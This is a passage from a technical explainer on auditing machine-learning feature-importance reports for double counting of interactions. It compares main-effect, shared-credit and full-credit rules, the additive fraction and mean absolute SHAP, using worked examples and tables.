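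In Oh's main example, a random forest predicts medical insurance charges. Smoking's in-context effect has an average size of 8,207 dollars, and its standalone effect 7,776. These averages are similar even though interactions are large among smokers. The other features raise the effect of smoking by an average of 7,198 dollars among smokers with a body-mass index of 30 or more, and reduce it by 8,804 among smokers with a lower index. The 7,198 figure comes from only seven people. Smoking and body-mass index also have the largest pair score, 3,464 dollars, compared with 899 for age and number of children. To check the in-context effect, Oh changed each person's smoking status in the data. The resulting change in the prediction correlated with the in-context effect at 0.96. These results describe the model and do not establish what causes medical costs.

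The method also labels each feature in each case. A feature is "standalone" if its effect is about the same in and out of context, and "inactive" if both effects are negligible. The other features can also amplify the effect, reverse it, switch it off ("gated") or make it unnecessary ("redundant"). "Redundant" describes how the model works, so the features need not be correlated. For example, if a model outputs 1 when at least one of two conditions holds, and both hold, each is redundant. If the model requires both conditions and only one holds, that one is gated. If each condition holds half the time, the pair's Shapley interaction score is −0.25 in both examples, so even a separate list of pair scores would not distinguish redundant from gated features here.

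In tests on trained models with known rules, the labels were correct in 86 to 88 per cent of cases, but only about 75 per cent for gated and redundant features. Applying the same labelling rules to Shapley interaction scores worked about as well, and Oh does not claim to detect interactions better than existing indices. The advantage of the labels is that they add information to a single score. In four real datasets, between 45 and 57 per cent of pairs of cases with nearly equal SHAP values had different labels.

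The original 2022 version of the method gives global scores for classifiers. For each feature, it counts the correct predictions for which that feature is enough on its own but the other features are not, and those that require both the feature and the others. The importance score is the sum of the two shares. The second share gives every feature in an interaction full credit, and printing it in a separate column would show readers which part of the scores can overlap.

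The labels also depend on how large an effect must be to count. Oh compared labels for trained models with labels for the true functions behind the data. With a threshold of 1 per cent of the output's standard deviation, 60 to 70 per cent of the labels agreed, because small irregularities in the trained models looked like interactions. With a threshold of 20 per cent, 97 per cent agreed, but this high threshold also labels more weak effects as inactive. Oh uses 10 per cent by default and reports the threshold with every explanation.

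## Checking a finished importance report for double counting

A finished importance report is often a bar chart with one bar per feature. To check it for double counting, a reviewer first finds out what total the scores refer to and which crediting rule was used, which requires only the documentation. The reviewer then compares the sum of the scores with that total, compares main-effect scores with full-credit scores, and tests claims about a group of features by removing the group. These last three steps require extra columns of scores or access to the model.

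Fumagalli and colleagues illustrate their three rules with a function that also suits this audit:

f = x1 + x2 + x3 + x1·x2 + x1·x2·x3,

where the features are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Each of the five terms is a separate ANOVA part with variance 1, so the total is 5.

| Feature | Main-effect score | Shared credit | Full credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1 | 1.83 | 3 |
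| x2 | 1 | 1.83 | 3 |
| x3 | 1 | 1.33 | 2 |
| Sum | 3 | 5 | 8 |

### Find the value function and its total

Shares of the output variance sum to the variance of the predictions, which is usually smaller than the variance of the outcomes. Mohammadi and colleagues show that when the outcome is a function plus noise, the Shapley shares sum to the outcome variance minus the noise variance. If the noise in the example has variance 1, the outcomes have variance 6, and correct shares add up to only 83 per cent of that, even though the report leaves nothing out.

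For loss-based scores, the total to compare against is a reduction in error, measured on the same data as the scores. For permutation importance, it is the rise in error from shuffling all columns independently, because each score is twice the full credit when the model is correct and the loss is squared error. The permutation scores in the example are 6, 6 and 4, which sum to 16. The matching total is 10, so the correct ratio is 1.6. Dividing by the explained variance of 5 instead would give 3.2.

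The reviewer should also note whether the method removes features marginally or conditionally. When features are correlated, this choice can change the sign of an interaction term.

### Identify the crediting rule

The name of the method usually reveals the rule. Fumagalli and colleagues sort more than 30 methods this way, and the common global ones are:

| Score | Rule | Total for the sum |
|---|---|---|
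| First-order Sobol index | Main effect | Variance of the predictions |
| Shapley effect | Shared credit | Variance of the predictions |
| SAGE | Shared credit | Error the model removes |
| Total Sobol index | Full credit | Variance of the predictions |
| LOCO | Full credit | Error the model removes |
| Permutation importance | Full credit | Rise in error with all columns shuffled |
| Mean absolute SHAP | None of the three | None |

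(For normalised Sobol indices and Shapley effects, the total is 1.)

The label "feature importance" often means permutation importance, as it does in the survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches* (2021). In the survey's loan data, the feature with the highest importance also has the highest interaction strength, so part of its score may also be counted in other features' scores. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) points out that neither permutation scores nor Shapley values separate main effects from interactions. Knowing how a method credits interactions therefore doesn't tell the reviewer how large they are.

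Some methods can give a feature more than full credit for an interaction. Gradient × input, a local method, multiplies each feature's value by the model's slope in that feature. For the model x1²·x2, it gives x1 a score of twice the prediction and x2 a score equal to the prediction, so the scores sum to three times the prediction.

### Compare the sum with the total

If the documentation doesn't state the rule, you can infer it from the sum of the scores when the features are independent and the report uses the variance form. A sum below the variance points to main-effect scores, and a sum above it points to full credit. In the example, the full-credit sum is 3 too high and the main-effect sum is 2 too low. These errors would be equal if features interacted only in pairs, so at least one interaction involves three or more features.

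A matching sum is harder to interpret because it can come from shared credit, from a model without interactions, or from an analyst rescaling the scores. *IMEX Interaction-Based Model Explanation* (2026) uses rescaling. It measures how much the predictions change when a feature is removed, then divides this by the total change over all features. The paper describes the results as directly comparable across features, which is true of their order, but the proportions do not show how much of the model depends on each feature.

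Rescaling the full-credit scores in the example divides them by 1.6, so they sum to 5. The three-way term still enters three scores, each with a weight of 0.625, so its total weight is 1.875. The pair term has a total weight of 1.25, and each main effect has only 0.625. The sum is right because the undercounted main effects offset the overcounted interactions.

The rescaled percentages look almost the same as shared credit:

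| Features removed | Rescaled full credit | Shared credit | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 37.5% | 36.7% | 60% |
| x3 | 25% | 26.7% | 40% |
| x1 and x2 | 75% | 73.3% | 80% |

Rescaling also means that a group's summed scores are no longer an upper bound on the loss from removing the group. The original scores of x1 and x2 sum to 120 per cent of the total, which is above the 80 per cent lost when both are removed, but the rescaled scores sum to only 75 per cent. In the earlier model x1·x2 + x3, the rescaled scores of x1 and x2 overstate the loss, because they sum to 67 per cent and removing both features loses 50 per cent.

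A reviewer with access to the model can detect rescaling by removing two features, one at a time, and dividing each loss by the printed percentage. For rescaled full credit, the ratio is the same for every feature, here 60/37.5 = 40/25 = 1.6. Multiplying the printed percentages by this ratio restores the original scores. For shared credit, the ratios are 1.64 for x1 and 1.5 for x3. (Two features with identical roles would have equal ratios under either rule, so the reviewer should pick features with different scores.)

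*IMEX* also has a score for pairs, which does subtract the duplicate. It divides the interaction between two features by the sum of all interactions that involve either of them, counting the interaction between the two only once. These scores are not shares of a common total either. In the model x1·x2 + x3·x4, each feature interacts with only one other, so the pairs (x1, x2) and (x3, x4) both score 100 per cent.

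Positive and negative interaction terms can also cancel in the sum. If x4 is an exact copy of x3 in the running example x1·x2 + x3, and we remove features conditionally, then the interaction term is 1 for x1 and x2 and −1 for x3 and x4, so the two terms sum to zero.

| Feature | Main-effect score | Shared credit | Full credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| x2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| x3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
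| x4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Sum | 2 | 2 | 2 |

All three sums equal the total of 2, but the full-credit scores count the product twice and omit x3's signal, while the main-effect scores count x3's signal twice and omit the product. A reviewer can therefore use a matching sum to rule out double counting only if they also know that no interaction term is negative.

### Compare main-effect with full-credit scores

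Comparing the two scores feature by feature reveals the cancellation. In the last table, full credit is 1 above the main-effect score for x1 and x2 and 1 below it for x3 and x4. If the features are independent and the scores use the variance form, the gaps consist only of interactions, so small gaps for every feature mean there is little double counting and the choice of rule hardly matters.

If the report also includes shared credit, the position of the shared score between the main-effect and full-credit scores shows how many features the interactions involve. In the audit example, x3 has a main-effect score of 1, a shared score of 1.33 and a full-credit score of 2. Sharing adds one third of the gap, as it does for any three-way interaction. For x1, the gap is 2 and sharing adds 0.83, or 42 per cent of it, which is the average of one half for the pair and one third for the three-way term.

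A shared score outside the gap indicates correlated features or an estimation error. The correlation can't be detected from the sum alone, because Shapley effects sum to the output variance even when inputs are dependent, as *Estimating Shapley Effects in Big-Data Emulation and Regression Settings* (2023) notes.

Fumagalli and colleagues made this comparison for a boosted-tree model of California house prices, using the variance form with marginal removal. The model explained 83 per cent of the variance in prices. Median income had almost no main effect but a strong full effect, mainly because of higher-order interactions with latitude and longitude. An analyst who saw only main-effect scores might have dropped income from the model.

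This result can be correct even if, as König and colleagues found, income is a useful predictor of California house prices on its own. They trained models on income alone, and such a model can also use the information about location that income carries. Marginal removal excludes that information.

The housing results also show why an audit has to start with the value function. The negative interaction term between latitude and longitude, mentioned earlier as a sign of redundancy, comes from the boosted-tree model. Under marginal removal, such a term can also arise because the two features' separate effects tend to have opposite signs for the same house. This is plausible in California, where places further north also tend to be further west. In a neural network trained on the same data and scored by the loss form, the same pair had a strongly positive term, and each coordinate alone had a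 negative score. Given the true latitude and a random longitude, the network's predictions were worse than the mean prediction.

On bike rental data, by contrast, only the score for whether a day was a working day differed much between the main-effect and full-credit columns. It was higher in the full-credit column because this feature interacts with the hour.

### How much any additive description can capture

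Dividing the sum of the main-effect scores by the total gives a single number for the whole report. In the audit example it is 3/5, or 0.6. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, from September 2026, calls this number the additive fraction of the model's variance. To compute it, the analyst draws a partial dependence curve for each feature, which gives the average prediction at each value of that feature, and adds up the centred curves and the mean prediction. The additive fraction is

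1 − (mean squared difference between the model and this sum) / (variance of the model's predictions).

The paper proves that, for independent features, no other sum of one-feature functions comes closer to the model. So no additive description, even one with better-chosen curves, can capture the remaining 40 per cent in the example. Apart from the type of curve and the data used to compute it, the statistic equals one minus an earlier interaction-strength measure by Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl.

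For independent features, the additive fraction also limits how much double counting there can be. Call it a, and let d be the number of features. Interactions make up 1 − a of the variance, and full credit counts each of them between 2 and d times, so

2 − a ≤ full-credit sum / total ≤ a + d·(1 − a).

For a = 0.6 and three features, the limits are 1.4 and 1.8, and the actual ratio is 1.6. With many features, the upper limit is too high to be useful, but the lower limit still gives the minimum double counting in a full-credit report.

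Correlation between features makes the additive fraction unreliable. Across 13 real datasets and four types of model, the partial dependence curves reproduced 70 per cent of the variance on average, which suggests that interactions account for the other 30 per cent. But curves built from SHAP values, which are also additive, reproduced 80 per cent, and 82 per cent after the researchers fitted a coefficient to each curve. The best additive description would therefore miss at most 18 per cent of the variance. In 48 per cent of the comparisons with other explanation methods, the other method reproduced more variance than the partial dependence curves, whose figure was supposed to be the maximum.

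The fitted coefficients provide a quick check. If the features are independent, every coefficient should be 1, and fitting them should not improve the match on new data. In simulations with independent features, the improvement stayed within 0.4 per cent of zero for three types of model and was slightly negative for random forests. At a correlation of 0.85, it ranged from 4 to 59 per cent. If the improvement is clear, the reviewer should not interpret one minus the additive fraction as the share of interactions.

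The additive fraction also depends on the scale of the output. One classifier often predicted probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, which have infinite log-odds. Its additive fraction on the log-odds scale was −2.11 because the researchers had to cap those infinite values at an arbitrary limit.

### Test group claims by removing the group

Suppose the report claims that x1 and x2 together account for a certain amount of the variance in the audit example. Removing both reduces the variance by 4, because only the main effect of x3 remains. Their full-credit scores sum to 6 and their shares to 3.67, so neither total equals that reduction. Keeping only x1 and x2 preserves 3. "Account for" could mean 3, 3.67 or 4, so the reviewer has to ask which the analyst intended.

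The reviewer can measure the loss with Jansen's formula for groups, taking the new values of x1 and x2 from the same random row to preserve any correlation between them. Correlation between the group and the other features still matters, so if the claim is about lost information, the reviewer needs to use conditional removal or a retrained model.

Group scores can double count too. If a report assigns 4 to the group of x1 and x2 and 2 to x3, the sum of 6 counts the three-way term twice, once in each score. The group scores therefore need their own comparison with the total.

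A group can score high even if only one of its members matters. In a model of survival on the Titanic, Fumagalli and colleagues found that the scores of feature pairs were very similar, because the passenger's sex dominated every pair that included it. The reviewer can check for this by comparing the loss from removing the whole group with the loss from removing only its strongest member. In the audit example, the loss from removing x1 is 3, and removing x2 as well adds only 1.

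### Mean absolute SHAP

Many reports rank features by mean absolute SHAP, the average size of a feature's Shapley values for individual predictions. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) reports that practitioners typically discard features with small values and focus on those with large ones. Covert and colleagues describe this global use of SHAP as heuristic. The Shapley values for each prediction split interactions equally among the participating features, but the global scores are no longer shares of a total because absolute values are taken before averaging.

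In the model x1 + x2 + 2·x1·x2, where the features are independent and equally likely to be −1 or 1, the SHAP value of x1 is x1 + x1·x2, which is its main effect plus half the interaction.

| x1 | x2 | Prediction | SHAP value of x1 | SHAP value of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | −1 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| −1 | 1 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two parts of x1's SHAP value cancel whenever x2 is −1, so its mean absolute value is 1. Taking the absolute value of each part before adding them gives 1 + 1 = 2. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* proposes this measure but notes that it lacks the theoretical justification of the usual additive measures. The measure removes the cancellation but still gives each feature only half of the interaction.

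The model x1 + x2, which has no interaction, also gives each feature a mean absolute SHAP value of 1. Adding an x1·x2 term with any coefficient from −2 to 2 leaves both scores at 1. At a coefficient of 2, the interaction accounts for two thirds of the variance, but the bar chart is the same as for the model without it.

The sum of the bars doesn't reveal double counting. It is 2 for both models, while the average distance of a prediction from the mean is 1 without the interaction and 2 with it. Comparing the sum with this distance would suggest double counting in the model without the interaction, but not in the model with it.

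The ranking can be wrong as well. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* includes a simulation with the function x1 + x3 + x2·x3 − 2·x2·x3·x4, in which mean absolute SHAP rates x1 and x3 as equally important and x2 and x4 as less important. Exact values for independent features of −1 or 1 follow the same pattern:

| Feature | Mean absolute SHAP | Shapley effect | Full credit |
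|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 | 0.67 | 1.83 | 5 |
| x3 | 1.08 | 2.83 | 6 |
| x4 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 4 |

Both variance-based rules put x1 last, but mean absolute SHAP puts it second, almost level with x3. The choice between full and shared credit doesn't explain this, since Shapley effects also use equal shares.

Replacing the absolute values with variances is not enough to recover the total. In the model x1 + x2 + 2·x1·x2, the SHAP values of x1 and x2 each have variance 2, for a sum of 4, but the predictions have variance 6. SHAP gives each feature half of the interaction, and half of a quantity has a quarter of its variance. Together, the two halves contribute 2 of the interaction's variance of 4. The other 2 comes from the covariance between the SHAP values.

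*Hoeffding HDMR, Sobol' HDMR and the Shapley Value* (Mara, 2025) gives the correction, which is to add the variance of each feature's SHAP values to their covariances with every other feature's SHAP values. Here the covariance is 1, so x1 and x2 each get 2 + 1 = 3. These are their Shapley effects, and they sum to 6. The SHAP values of all features sum to the prediction minus its mean, so a reviewer can get the same result, without further model runs, by computing the covariance between each column of SHAP values and the predictions. If features are correlated, the results are Shapley effects only if the SHAP values were computed with conditional removal, though they sum to the variance of the predictions either way.

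The corrected scores are still shares, so they don't show how much depends on each feature. SHAP interaction values, which *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) describes, give more detail by replacing each prediction's list of SHAP values with a matrix. The matrix splits each pair's interaction equally between two cells, and each diagonal cell contains the rest of that feature's SHAP value. In the current example, the diagonal entry for x1 is x1 and each of the pair's two cells contains x1·x2, so both parts are visible before any averaging. Adding the diagonal entry and both of the pair's cells gives x1 + 2·x1·x2, whose variance is 5, the full credit of x1. The matrix doesn't separate interactions among three or more features as cleanly. In the audit example, the diagonal entry for x1 is x1 − x1·x2·x3/6, which includes part of the three-way term as well as the main effect.
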